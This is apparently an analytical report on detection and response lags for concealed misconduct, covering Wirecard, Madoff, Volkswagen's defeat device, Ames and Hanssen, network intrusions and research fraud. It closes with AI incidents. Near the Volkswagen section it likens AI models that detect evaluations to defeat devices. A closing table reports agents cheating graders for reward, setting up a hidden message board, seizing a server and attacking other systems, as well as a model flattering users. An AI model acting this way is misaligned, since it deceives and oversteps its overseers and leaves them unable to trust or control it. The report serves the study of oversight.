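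Large companies can also push back harder. When the reporter McLean questioned Enron's accounts, Jeffrey Skilling, then its chief executive, called her questions "unethical" and hung up. The company then sent a team to New York to meet her, and its founder, Kenneth Lay, tried unsuccessfully to stop the story by calling one of her editors, according to Nieman Reports' *Reporting on Business*.

### The cost of being early

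A short seller can be right about a fraud and still lose money. If the $50 share in the earlier example climbed to $120 before the fraud came out, buying back 1,000 shares would cost $120,000, for a loss of $70,000. Someone who buys a share can lose only what they paid for it, but a short seller's loss has no upper limit. As the price rises, the short seller's broker demands more money as security, and the lender may ask for the shares back. Either can force her to buy back the shares at a loss before the fraud is exposed.

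A successful fraud increases a short seller's risk of loss because its false profits push up the share price. This risk also gives the short seller a strong reason to publish, since each month of waiting adds to the borrowing fees and the risk. But publishing can lead to lawsuits and investigations, and in the Wirecard case the German authorities pursued the critics for a time.

Short sellers can target only companies with publicly traded shares that they can borrow. The blood-testing company Theranos never listed its shares, and a newspaper reporter exposed it. Short sellers can't target an AI developer that stays private either. They also have little reason to look for a bookkeeper's theft at a large company, because the loss would be too small to move the share price.

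### Activist short selling in 2025 and 2026

Activist short selling depends on a few small firms, so one departure can matter. In January 2025 Nate Anderson announced that he was closing Hindenburg Research, famous for its reports on the truck maker Nikola and India's Adani Group. He said no particular threat had prompted the decision.

The legal risk has also grown. Federal prosecutors charged Andrew Left, another prominent activist, with securities fraud in 2024 and later won a conviction. Other firms responded by changing the warnings on their reports, according to Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print*. Muddy Waters used to say that it intended to begin buying back "a substantial majority" of its borrowed shares on publication, and it now adds "possibly all".

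Short sellers' reports still move prices. Shares in the clothing maker Gildan Activewear fell by almost 19 percent in a day in June 2026 after a short seller questioned its sales practices and growth, as RTTNews reported in *Gildan Activewear Stock Drops Following Short Seller Report; Co. Reaffirms 2026 Guidance*. In November, Scorpion Capital accused the French drug company Abivax of misunderstanding its only drug. Scorpion said laboratory tests it had commissioned suggested that the drug might work through general toxic effects on cells. Abivax called the report inaccurate and misleading.

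### Are short sellers manipulators?

Critics say that an activist can borrow and sell shares, publish an alarming report, and buy the shares back while other investors panic, before the company can reply. The Abivax case shows how this could be profitable, whoever turns out to be right about the company's drug. Abivax shares fell 17 percent on the day Scorpion Capital published its report and recovered about 10 percent the following Monday, after the company's rebuttal, according to *Short Seller Scorpion Capital Targets Abivax’s Obefazimod* (2026). A $100 share would have fallen to $83 and then risen to about $91, so a short seller who bought back on the first day would have made nearly twice as much as one who waited until Monday. Scorpion had disclosed that it planned to begin buying back a substantial portion of its position on publication.

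Some wider evidence supports the critics. *The Long and Short of It* (Blocher, Engelberg and Reed, 2010) presents evidence that short sellers manipulate prices at the end of the year, although they can do this without making a false accusation. The law professor Joshua Mitts found that prices often fell and then rebounded after negative articles, which he saw as a sign of widespread manipulation. A response sent to the SEC in defense of short sellers objected that only 21 percent of the articles were by people who had sold the shares short. It also argued that nearly all of the rebound came from articles published within ten days of a company's earnings announcement, when prices swing anyway.

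Short sellers seem to have been right, on average, that the companies that fought back against them were overpriced. Among 266 companies that threatened short sellers, took action against them or accused them of lying or breaking the law, shares trailed the market by about 2 percent a month over the next year, or more than 20 percent in total. If most of the short sellers' accusations had been false, the shares should have recovered once investors had time to check.

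An overpriced share doesn't prove fraud, and nobody has a reliable count of how many fraud accusations turn out to be correct. Karpoff and Lou's results can't provide one because they concern companies already known to have misreported.

To see why the missing count matters, suppose that 100 of 1,000 large companies are committing fraud, in line with the estimate by Dyck and colleagues. If short sellers targeted half of the fraudulent companies and a tenth of the honest ones, they would target 50 fraudulent companies and 90 honest ones. Only 36 percent of their targets would be fraudulent, even though they were five times as likely to target a fraudulent company as an honest one. A regulator who investigated all 140 would still find half of the frauds while examining only 14 percent of the companies.

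## Why did Wirecard last twelve years after the first accusation?

When short sellers and journalists accused Wirecard, Germany's regulator put much of its effort into investigating the accusers. The company reported €2 billion of revenue for 2018, and its shares were worth more than €24 billion at their peak that August. It collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist.

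*Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020), by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), is the fullest official account of the supervisors' part. It examines how German bodies checked Wirecard's accounts. McCrum's *Wirecard* (2020) covers the company's history from its founding. Dan McCrum is the *Financial Times* (FT) reporter whose articles questioned the accounts from 2015. He was later a target of a criminal complaint, so he is a party to the dispute as well as a witness.

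### How invented profits could become invented cash

A shop that takes card payments needs an acquirer, a licensed company that collects the money through the card network and passes it to the shop. Wirecard owned a bank with a license to do this in Europe. Wirecard said that in many other countries it had no license and relied on partner companies, known as third-party acquirers, which processed the payments and owed Wirecard a share of the fees. The three largest were in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines.

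Suppose shops paid a partner €100 in fees and the partner kept €60. Wirecard would record €100 of revenue, €60 of costs and €40 of profit. Wirecard had no contract with the shops, so anyone checking the €100 relied heavily on what the partner reported.

The €40 should then have reached a Wirecard bank account. An invented profit is usually hard to hide at this point, because the bank can confirm that no money came in. Wirecard said that the money due to it went into escrow accounts instead, as security for its promise to cover the partners' losses, for example when a customer reversed a payment. A trustee controlled those accounts, but Wirecard counted the balances as its own cash. If a partner's business was fictitious, two sets of false papers were enough to support it, one from the partner showing the sales and one from the trustee showing the money.

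Almost all of Wirecard's profit seems to have depended on these arrangements. According to internal documents that the FT reported in April 2019, the three partners accounted for 95 percent of the company's 2016 earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. Those earnings were €307 million, so the rest of the business earned about €15 million. The missing €1.9 billion was more than the total net profit of about €1.4 billion that Wirecard had reported from 2010 to 2018.

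### The accusers of 2008

In 2008 the head of a German shareholder association, the SdK, published an attack on Wirecard that suggested irregularities in its balance sheet. EY investigated the accusation in a special audit, and the next year it replaced the small Munich firm that had been Wirecard's regular auditor.

Two SdK managers had bet against Wirecard's shares without disclosing it. Both received prison sentences, as the member of parliament Lothar Binding recalled in *Wirecard Newsletter 1* (2020). The affair left the impression that Wirecard was the victim of a smear campaign. But the convictions did not settle whether the two were right about Wirecard's accounts, since an accuser can hide a financial interest and still be correct.

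The twelve years run from the first accusation in 2008 to Wirecard's collapse in 2020, but nobody has established that the fraud behind the collapse already existed in 2008. AP's *Germany Trial* (2024) reports that prosecutors allege managers falsified the balance sheets from 2015 onward, which would mean the fraud lasted about five years. It may have started earlier, since prosecutors, like cartel authorities, tend to date an offense from the earliest point they can prove.

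### What outsiders saw from 2015 to 2017

In April 2015 the FT began a series called House of Wirecard, which suggested, based on inconsistencies in the accounts, that the balance sheet had a €250 million hole. Wirecard responded with letters from a London law firm and hired a public relations company. In November J Capital Research reported that Wirecard's Asian operations were far smaller than it claimed. Wirecard said short sellers had paid for the report. Bank analysts toured the Asian offices and came back with favorable impressions, although seeing desks and staff could not confirm that distant customers existed.

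In February 2016 anonymous short sellers calling themselves Zatarra published a dossier accusing Wirecard of fraud, corruption and money laundering. Much of it concerned money laundering and illegal gambling, so even a regulator who believed it might not have looked at the escrow accounts. The next month BaFin opened an investigation into whether people betting against Wirecard had used the dossier to manipulate the market.

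BaFin passed a magazine article about the allegations to the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), which examined listed companies' accounts before BaFin could step in. FREP was already examining Wirecard's 2014 accounts because the company's turn had come up in a rotation. In September 2016 a whistleblower told FREP of concerns about the right part of the accounts, the sums Wirecard owed and was owed in its acquiring business, and included links to the FT series. FREP closed the examination three months later, having found no sign of errors.

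ESMA concluded that FREP should have focused on the items that mattered most to Wirecard's business and been more skeptical when examining the allegations. ESMA's reviewers tried to avoid hindsight, but that is hard to do. The 2014 accounts also predate the period in the indictment, so even a flawless examination of them might have found nothing false.

FREP's decision not to open another examination is harder to defend. It did not examine the accounts for 2015, 2016 or 2017 at the time, even after *Manager Magazin* renewed the accusations in February 2017, and BaFin did not ask it to. Prosecutors say the results for all three years were false, according to DW's *Wirecard fraud trial begins in Germany*.

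In 2017 EY gave Wirecard a clean audit, and its shares more than doubled that year. In September 2018 the company joined the DAX, then an index of Germany's 30 leading listed companies, and pension funds that tracked the index bought its shares automatically.

### Insiders speak and the regulator bans short selling

By then, Wirecard's own lawyers in Singapore had begun investigating three members of the finance team. In March 2018 an internal whistleblower had alleged a plan to send the company's money to India through third parties so that it would come back looking like revenue, a practice known as round-tripping. By October whistleblowers feared that someone had quashed the investigation, and they contacted the FT. The internal report had reached people who could investigate but apparently could not overrule the executives above them.

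The FT published its first article based on the insiders' material on January 30, 2019, describing suspected forged and backdated contracts. Wirecard called the article false. BaFin responded in two directions:

- It asked FREP on February 15 to examine Wirecard's accounts for the first half of 2018.
- It opened a market manipulation investigation, banned short selling of Wirecard shares for two months from February 18, and filed a criminal complaint on April 10 against traders and two journalists.

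BaFin defended the ban by citing Wirecard's "importance for the economy" and a threat to market confidence. FDP, Linke und Grüne's *Sondervotum, Kapitel A* (2021), the three opposition parties' dissenting opinion in a later parliamentary inquiry, describes how the ban came about. Munich prosecutors had passed a story from Wirecard on to BaFin without checking it. According to the story, FT staff had tried to bribe the news agency Bloomberg to join in the negative coverage, and Bloomberg wanted €6 million from Wirecard to turn the offer down. The sources were a convicted British money launderer and Jan Marsalek, Wirecard's chief operating officer.

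The three parties called the ban unlawful. They had political reasons to be severe, since an election was three months away, but the governing parties also found fault. A Christian Democrat lawmaker blamed the Social Democrat finance minister, Olaf Scholz, for not stopping the ban, while a Social Democrat said that EY "could and should have noticed the accounting fraud", according to an AP report in the Daily Herald. ESMA's review helps little here because it covered only the supervision of accounts, and ESMA had itself given the ban a positive opinion in 2019.

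The Munich prosecutors eventually dropped the cases against the journalists, and the FT kept publishing in the meantime. In March 2019 its reporters visited the registered address of one Philippine partner and found a retired seaman and his family, who were puzzled to learn that their home was listed as the address of an international payments business. EY approved Wirecard's 2018 accounts the following month.

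Investors and lenders kept supplying money after the first article based on insiders' evidence. Wirecard announced a €900 million investment from the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank in April and sold €500 million of bonds in September. The total of €1.4 billion gives some idea of how much a slow response can cost.

### The check that ended it

In October 2019 the FT published documents indicating that Wirecard units in Dubai and Dublin had inflated their profits, and that customers named in papers given to EY did not exist. Investors pressed for an independent investigation, and on October 21 Wirecard appointed KPMG, another large audit firm, to conduct one. A few days later FREP, on which BaFin was relying, decided to wait for KPMG's results before finishing its own examination. The investigation Wirecard commissioned therefore delayed the official one by six months.

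KPMG asked for the trustee's bank statements, and Wirecard could not produce them. The Singapore trustee that had supplied the earlier papers had cut ties with Wirecard around the time KPMG started work. KPMG could trace €85 million that two partners had paid into accounts at Wirecard's bank, but it also found €250 million in unsecured credit lines from Wirecard to those partners.

KPMG reported on April 28, 2020, that it could not verify that most of Wirecard's profits from 2016 to 2018 were genuine. Wirecard told investors that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence. On May 7 and again on May 14, BaFin concluded that it had no substantial doubts about how FREP was conducting its examination. Yet on June 2, BaFin filed a criminal complaint against Wirecard because it suspected that the company's statement to investors was misleading.

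EY was still auditing the 2019 accounts. In March it had received documents, supposedly from a new trustee in the Philippines, that listed €1.9 billion at two banks there, BPI and BDO. On June 16 the banks told EY that the documents were "spurious". EY refused to approve the accounts. Wirecard acknowledged on June 22 that the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency three days later.

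The banks' direct answer thus exposed in one day what the trustee's papers had concealed. According to Going Concern's *German Investigator Can Confidently Prove EY Was Unbelievably Bad At Auditing Wirecard*, which quotes Bloomberg, the parliamentary inquiry's special investigator listed about 11 occasions when EY failed to take steps that might have uncovered the fraud. The investigator also found that much of EY's evidence came from Wirecard's own statements rather than from neutral parties such as banks. This account of a classified report came from an anonymous source, but the opposition parties criticized EY on the same grounds. EY said in 2020 that several parties around the world had carried out an elaborate fraud intended to deceive it. That may explain why a forged paper looked convincing, but it doesn't explain why it took until 2020 to get an answer directly from the banks.

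### A short detection lag and a long response lag

The response lag depends on which accusation counts as the first credible one.

| Accusation or warning | Date | Time until the collapse in June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| SdK's attack | 2008 | About 12 years |
| First FT articles | April 2015 | 5 years 2 months |
| Whistleblower's tip to FREP | September 2016 | 3 years 9 months |
| First FT article based on insiders' material | January 2019 | 17 months |
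| KPMG's report | April 2020 | 2 months |

The SdK's attack is a doubtful starting point, because the accusers hid their financial interest and no one has shown that the accounts were false at the time. The FT articles or the whistleblower's tip are better starting points. If the fraud began in January 2015, as prosecutors allege, FREP heard of it within 20 months, so the detection lag was under two years. The response lag was between almost four and just over five years. If the fraud began earlier, the detection lag was longer but the response lag was the same.

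This split affects how the earlier estimates compare. The 24-month median in the SEC cases includes any time supervisors spent ignoring warnings, while ACFE's 12-month median excludes the time taken to respond. An AI developer might likewise receive a sound report of a model's misbehavior within weeks but leave the model running for much longer.

More investigators would probably not have shortened Wirecard's response lag much. ESMA found that BaFin and FREP had adequate resources and highly skilled staff. The main problem was how they divided the work. BaFin could take over an examination only if it had substantial doubts about FREP's handling, but FREP did not give it enough detail to form any. Confidentiality rules also limited what information they could share, and they disagreed about which of them should deal with suspected fraud.

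BaFin and FREP both had to notify prosecutors if they suspected a crime. They believed this required strong evidence, and ESMA thought they might lack the powers to collect it. Within BaFin, the team responsible for accounts did not hear about some press articles and heard about complaints late. Some members of the market abuse team had traded Wirecard securities, a possible conflict of interest, but ESMA did not show that this influenced any decision.

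The heads of both bodies stepped down in early 2021, and Scholz announced more powers for BaFin. Germany's audit regulator, APAS, fined EY €500,000 in 2023 and barred it from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public-interest entities for two years. The ban was probably the heavier penalty, since the fine was tiny compared with the missing €1.9 billion.

### The trial and Markus Braun's defense

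Markus Braun, Wirecard's chief executive from 2002 to 2020, has been on trial in Munich with two other former managers since December 2022. The indictment accuses them of gang fraud that cost lending banks €3.1 billion. The court plans to give its verdict on January 14, 2027, after more than 300 days of hearings, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* (2026). Prosecutors still have to present their sentencing demands, as Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) reported.

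Braun denies the charges. He says the partner business was real and that Marsalek and others stole its revenue through a hidden network of companies. His written reply to the indictment, *Stellungnahme zur Anklage*, argues that the manipulations served only to hide this theft. If so, the forged papers deceived Braun as well as EY. The reply lists "shadow" partners that took in almost €900 million and accuses the main prosecution witness, Oliver Bellenhaus, of concealing those payments. Bellenhaus ran Wirecard's Dubai subsidiary and has admitted his part in the fraud, which gives him a reason to spread the blame.

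A company can circulate its own money, so large payments do not prove that it has real customers. Visa and Mastercard could not find the transactions, according to ForkLog. The insolvency administrator, Michael Jaffé, testified that Wirecard had used up €1.1 billion, according to Vindobona's *Wirecard Scandal* (2025). In September 2026 the judges found flaws in Braun's claim to be a victim, and a long prison sentence looked more likely, according to dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026). In a separate civil case centered on Braun, a Munich court ordered former board members in 2024 to pay €140 million in damages, according to Baker McKenzie's *Wirecard board members liable for EUR 140 million* (2025).

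If the court accepts Braun's claim that managers robbed the company and deceived him as chief executive, Wirecard will look more like occupational fraud. If it accepts the prosecutors' version, the case was corporate fraud led from the top. Either way, the accounts were false and the same supervisors received the warnings.

The trial is slow partly because German judges must hear the evidence themselves in court, according to The Irish Times' *Wirecard trial shows the risks of slow legal process* (2026). Marsalek fled to Russia, and much of the business took place in Asia. Braun has spent more than six years in custody without a verdict, which his lawyers call disproportionate for a man presumed innocent.

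### Were the warnings about Bernard Madoff ignored in the same way?

Bernard Madoff ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, a type of fraud in which a manager pays earlier investors with money from later ones. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst in Boston, studied Madoff's returns for an employer that wanted to match them and concluded that they were impossible. He reported Madoff to the SEC in May 2000 and several times afterward, including in a 2005 memorandum that listed about 30 warning signs. The scheme ended in December 2008, when clients hit by the financial crisis tried to withdraw more money than Madoff had and he confessed to his sons. The response lag from Markopolos's first report was eight and a half years.

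In 2009 the SEC's inspector general reviewed the agency's failure to catch Madoff and counted six substantive complaints since 1992. SEC staff had examined Madoff's business three times and investigated it twice, but had never checked his supposed trades against an independent record. In 2006 they obtained his account number at the clearing house that would have held the shares. Madoff expected them to check the account and thought he was finished, but they did not check it. As at Wirecard, investigators questioned the suspect at length but did not make a simple request to an outside institution.

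SEC staff also discounted Markopolos because he was neither an employee nor an investor, much as German officials distrusted Wirecard's critics for being short sellers. But the SEC didn't try to prosecute him, so hostility toward accusers can't be the only reason warnings fail.

Two notorious cases can't show how often regulators ignore good warnings, because the cases became notorious partly because of the long delay. A warning that leads to a quick inspection and a modest fine attracts little attention, as does a false warning that officials rightly dismiss. A fair test would follow every detailed complaint a regulator received in a given year, record which proved correct, and measure how long each took to resolve.

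## How long does concealment last under direct testing and surveillance?

The officials who missed the Wirecard and Madoff frauds mostly read documents and questioned people. Testing the subject directly or recording its actions around the clock should expose misconduct sooner, and ACFE's 2026 survey seems to confirm this. The median fraud lasted six months when found by surveillance, seven when found by automated monitoring, and eight when found by reconciling accounts (comparing the ledger with another record, such as a bank statement). The median was 24 months when the police informed the employer.

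The gap between six and 24 months suggests that monitoring and the police find different frauds. ACFE suggests from these figures that active methods can uncover fraud up to four times faster than passive ones, but the gap can't measure how well either method works. Suppose all frauds were alike, and that each month monitoring found 5 percent of those still running while the police found 0.1 percent. Monitoring would catch 50 times as many frauds, but the median duration would be the same for both, because both would draw on the same shrinking pool.

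The median loss was also higher in cases that came to light through the police ($500,000) than in those that came to light through surveillance ($66,000). Large frauds tend to last longer regardless of how they are found. These medians are based on only 32 police cases and 34 surveillance cases.

Frauds lasted a median of nine months at employers that monitored their data and 16 months at employers that didn't. If the chance of discovery was constant from month to month, about 7 percent of ongoing frauds were discovered each month with monitoring and about 4 percent without it.

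Monitoring itself can't explain most of that difference. It was the first to detect no more than 5 percent of all frauds, and about half of the employers had it, so it caught at most a tenth of the frauds at those employers. If it had caught none of them, the median time to detection there would have risen only from nine months to about ten.

Something else must explain the other six months. Monitoring may give auditors leads, or discourage the kinds of fraud that would have lasted longest. But as with hotlines, the employers that use monitoring differ in other ways. Among victim organizations with at least 100 employees, 58 percent had such monitoring, compared with 17 percent of smaller ones. The larger organizations were also more likely to have every other control in the survey.

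### Volkswagen and the predictable test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed direct emissions tests for years while breaking the rules those tests were meant to enforce. Regulators measured the exhaust in a laboratory on a chassis dynamometer, where the car stays in place with its wheels on rollers while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds.

The software in Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests from the steering wheel's position, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. A car being tested on rollers speeds up and slows down without anyone turning the wheel, which almost never happens on a road. When the readings matched a test, the software turned the emissions controls fully on. The rest of the time it weakened them, and the cars emitted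 nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

Software of this kind is called a defeat device. Volkswagen's engineers began planning theirs in about 2006, after realizing that a new engine could not satisfy both customers and stricter American emissions limits. According to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, the company first installed it in 2009 model-year cars. Those cars went on sale in 2008.

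The EPA had two ways of checking cars already on the road, and neither detected the cheating. Manufacturers ran one program themselves. In the other, the EPA tested a few dozen vehicles a year at its own laboratory. The software could recognize the test there too, so more laboratory tests would not have exposed the cheating.

The discovery came from road tests. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, hired researchers at West Virginia University to test three diesel vehicles, a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, with measuring equipment carried on board. Both Volkswagens emitted far too much and the BMW did not, according to a summary published by the Swiss university EPFL. The BMW's result made it harder to blame the equipment or the road conditions. *Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing* (2022) notes, in a short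 history of software failures, that the researchers had been hired to do standard emissions tests.

The council published the results in May 2014 and reported them to the EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB), so the detection lag was nearly six years. Volkswagen took another 16 months to admit what it had done. During that time it blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but CARB tested the updated cars and found that their emissions were still too high. The regulators then refused to approve the next year's models without a proper explanation. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* says Volkswagen made the admission in September 2015, after the two agencies had demanded it.

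By then the software was in about 11 million cars worldwide. Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to three felonies. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* states that the company had also lied and obstructed justice to keep the scheme going.

A team led by Levchenko, a computer scientist in San Diego, later found the code responsible. Volkswagen's engineers had labeled it the "acoustic condition", a name that didn't indicate its purpose. The team got copies of the software from Volkswagen's maintenance website and from forums for car enthusiasts. Outsiders could have obtained the evidence earlier, but they needed a reason to look for it.

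*Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) puts much of the blame on the test, arguing that regulators relied on a single, precisely defined procedure. This made it trivial for programmers to write software that recognized the test and switched off the emissions controls at all other times. Europe has since adopted a newer driving cycle, but software can recognize any fixed cycle.

One remedy is to change the test slightly each time. In *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), researchers drove a diesel car through two altered versions of the old European test cycle, keeping within 15 kilometers per hour of the official speeds. One version raised nitrogen oxides by only about 24 milligrams per kilometer, within the allowed margin. The other raised them by 404 milligrams per kilometer, to 3.24 times the official result. Both altered tests produced less carbon dioxide than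 the official one. Carbon dioxide rises with the amount of fuel burned, so a harder-working engine probably doesn't explain the increase. Only one of the two alterations exposed the problem, so a tester would need to try several.

Passing a test is weak evidence of good behavior if the subject can tell that it is being tested. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) finds the same problem in AI models that can recognize when they are being evaluated.

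### Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen

Intelligence agencies watch their staff more closely than most employers do. They run background checks, give lie detector tests and employ specialists to catch spies. Aldrich Ames, one of those specialists at the CIA, sold secrets to Moscow from April 1985 until the FBI arrested him almost nine years later, in February 1994. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who also worked against Soviet intelligence, first sold secrets in 1979. The FBI arrested him 21 years later, in February 2001, though he had stopped spying for years at a time.

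The CIA knew something was wrong because it lost many of its Soviet sources in 1985 and 1986. In 1994 the US Senate's intelligence committee criticized the agency for searching too slowly for the cause. Ames passed lie detector tests in 1986 and 1991. In 1989 a colleague reported that Ames seemed to be living beyond his means. Ames had paid $540,000 in cash for a house, on a salary of less than $70,000.

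Investigators made the crucial connection only in 1992, when they compared dates and found that large bank deposits had followed his meetings with a Soviet diplomat. If the colleague's report counts as the first credible accusation, the detection lag was about four and a half years and the response lag was a little over four. But the report was about money rather than spying, so the CIA had less evidence to act on than Germany's regulators had with Wirecard.

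In 2003 the Justice Department's inspector general concluded that weak internal security had protected Hanssen more than his own cleverness. The FBI never gave him a lie detector test in his 25-year career. In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor that he suspected Hanssen of spying, partly because of unexplained cash, but the supervisor did not follow up. Hanssen later searched the FBI's case files for signs that investigators suspected him. The computer system could track such searches, but the FBI rarely checked them.

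The FBI also became convinced that the spy worked at the CIA, and it spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer. It identified Hanssen because it paid a former Russian intelligence officer about $7 million for part of Moscow's file on the spy. The material included a recording of Hanssen's voice and a plastic bag with his fingerprints.

More lie detector tests might not have caught either man. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (National Research Council, 2003) gives an example of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the ten, about 1,600 honest employees would also fail. If they set it so that only about 40 people failed, eight of the ten spies would pass. At that setting, a spy would have a 64 percent chance of passing two tests if the results were independent. A pass can do harm if it persuades investigators to look elsewhere.

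As with Wirecard and Madoff, selection bias makes these two famous cases a poor guide to how long concealment usually lasts.

### Computer intruders

Companies watch their computer networks much more closely, and software there can record activity every second. The security firm Mandiant investigates break-ins and reports the dwell time, the time from break-in to detection, which is close to a detection lag. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median dwell time of 14 days for the firm's 2025 investigations.

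Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Attacker Dwell Time Drops to Just 24 Days* reports that median dwell time, the time attackers go undetected in a network, fell from 416 days in Mandiant's 2011 report to 24 days in the year to September 2020. Mandiant reported in 2024 that the median was 16 days in 2022 and 10 in 2023. It rose to 11 days in 2024 and 14 in 2025.

Part of the long fall in the time before discovery could come from attackers announcing themselves rather than from better detection. Ransomware groups lock a victim's files and demand money to unlock them, so they have no reason to stay hidden once the files are locked. In 2025, attackers informed the victim in 14 percent of all Mandiant's cases and in 44 percent of those involving ransomware. *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) reported that the median time before discovery in 2024 was five days when attackers informed the victim.

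Attackers' announcements still can't explain most of the fall. In 2025 the median was nine days when the victim's own staff found the intrusion and 25 days when an outsider told them, according to CSO Online's *Faster attacks and ‘recovery denial’ ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026). Without the cases in which attackers informed the victim, Mandiant's overall median would lie between those two figures, so it would be at most 25 days, still far below 416.

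This calculation still includes some ransomware cases that staff discovered themselves, perhaps because their files no longer opened. Figures from another security firm suggest that these cases make only a modest difference. Sophos (2025) found a median of seven days across the emergencies it was called to in 2024, with four days for ransomware and 11.5 for everything else. Leaving out ransomware therefore raised the median by 4.5 days.

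A change in the kinds of break-in that Mandiant investigates probably matters more. Its early reports concentrated on espionage by foreign states, and spies want to stay hidden. In 2025, the median time to detect espionage was 122 days, or about four months. If the 416 days also came mostly from espionage, the like-for-like fall is about 70 percent rather than 97 percent, which is still a large improvement.

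North Korean IT workers also lasted a median of 122 days before detection. They use false identities to get remote jobs with foreign companies and earn money for the North Korean state. They resemble dishonest employees more closely than outside hackers do, because the company gives them access. Their median is about a third of the 12 months in ACFE's survey, which may be because companies monitor computers more closely than expense claims and invoices. It could also be because companies and police have been looking for these workers in particular.

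Intruders stay hidden longest on equipment that monitoring doesn't cover, such as routers that can't run the usual detection software. Break-ins using BRICKSTORM, a program designed for such equipment, lasted an average of 393 days. Many companies delete their activity logs after 90 days, so by the time they discover an intrusion of that length, they have lost the record of roughly its first 300 days. Kutscher (2026) warns in *M-Trends 2026* that this leaves them unable to see how the attacker got in. As with cartels, some recorded durations could also be too short if investigators date the start from the earliest surviving evidence.

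Constant monitoring by specialists may shorten the lag further. The median lag in 2024 was seven days in Sophos's emergency cases alone, and two days when Sophos added cases from customers whose networks it monitors all the time. Sophos sells that monitoring, and customers who pay for it may be better protected in other ways.

Mandiant's red teams, which attack clients' networks with permission to test their defenses, need an average of five to seven days to reach their goals. A real intruder of similar skill who went undetected for the current median of about two weeks would have about twice the time needed.

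### Research fraud

Scientists who invent their data face much less direct checking. Other researchers review a paper before a journal publishes it, but they rarely see the raw data. Like auditors looking at a forged invoice, they have to judge the work mainly from what its author gives them.

Journals can retract, or formally withdraw, papers they conclude are unreliable. Steen, Casadevall and Fang (2013), in *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?*, examined 2,047 retracted papers, mostly in biomedicine, and found that journals took an average of about 33 months to retract them. The sample includes papers with honest errors, and the 33 months include the time that journals and universities spent investigating, so the figure does not measure how long fraud went undetected.

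The average time from publication to retraction was about 50 months for papers published up to 2002 and 24 months for later ones. Journals may have become quicker, but the comparison exaggerates any improvement, because a paper published in 2008 could enter the sample only if its journal retracted it within about four years, whereas one from 1990 had more than 20. The researchers acknowledged that some recent papers that needed retraction had probably not been identified yet.

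Colleagues and readers often report suspected research fraud. Three young researchers exposed Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist, in 2011, and university committees later found fraud in 55 of his publications. Readers gave the first warning about Yoshitaka Fujii, a Japanese anesthesiologist. Three researchers wrote to a journal in 2000 that his results were too uniform to be believable, yet he went on publishing for more than a decade.

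In 2012 the British anesthetist John Carlisle calculated how likely the figures in 168 of Fujii's trials were to arise by chance, and found that some of the patterns were almost impossible. He needed only the published tables, and the check worked because invented numbers often lack the random variation of real ones. A Japanese inquiry the same year found fabricated data in 172 of Fujii's papers. The response lag, counted from the readers' letter, was about 12 years.

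Systematic searches find much that casual readers miss. For *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (2016), Bik, Casadevall and Fang inspected the images in 20,621 papers published from 1995 to 2014. They found problems in nearly 800 of the papers (3.8 percent), such as the same picture presented as two different results. At least half of those papers showed signs of deliberate manipulation. Some of the pictures had been in print for almost 20 years, but few people had compared them carefully.

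The durations in the table mix medians, averages and single cases, so only the large differences between them mean much.

| Setting | Duration | Who found it | Type of check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee fraud, found by monitoring or surveillance | 6–7 months (median) | Employer | Continuous or repeated observation |
| Employee fraud, found by reconciling accounts | 8 months (median) | Employer | Comparison with another record |
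| Employee fraud, reported by police | 24 months (median) | Police | Outside investigation |
| Volkswagen's diesel cars | Nearly 6 years, then 16 months to an admission | University researchers | Measurement outside the official test |
| Aldrich Ames | Almost 9 years | CIA and FBI | Bank deposits compared with meetings |
| Robert Hanssen | 21 years, with breaks | FBI, through a paid source | Part of Moscow's own file |
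| Computer intruders, all cases | 14 days (median) | Victim's own staff in 52% of cases | Mostly automated monitoring |
| Computer intruders, espionage | 122 days (median) | Victims and outsiders | Monitoring with gaps in coverage |
| Retracted research papers | 33 months (average) | Often colleagues and readers | Rereading and statistical checks |

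## How quickly have AI developers found misbehavior in their own models?

AI developers can record almost everything their models do, much as companies record activity on their networks. In the few incidents for which developers have published dates, someone usually noticed a problem within days or weeks. Stopping it sometimes took much longer because the people who could act on the warning did not receive it or were not alarmed by it.

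Nearly all the dates come from OpenAI, which has published detailed accounts of two failures. The table separates open faults, which are visible in a model's ordinary output, from concealed ones, which are not. "Missing" means that OpenAI's accounts don't give the date.

| Incident | Type | Start | First signal | Confirmation | Fix | Finder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters users | Open | April 24, 2025 | Before launch, date missing | April 27 | April 28–29 | Expert testers, then users |
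| Agents cheat in training and earn rewards | Concealed from the grader | Missing | Missing | By August 26, 2026 | Training stopped July 25 | Later review of written reasoning |
| Agents set up a message board | Partly concealed | May 12, 2026 | About May 26 | June 27 | July 5, then July 20 | Staff, then a security alert |
| Agents take over a software server | Partly concealed | June 26, 2026 | June 27 | July 5 | July 5–6 | Security alerts |
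| Agents attack other OpenAI systems | Partly concealed | July 9, 2026 | July 19 | July 19–20 | From July 20 | Security alert |
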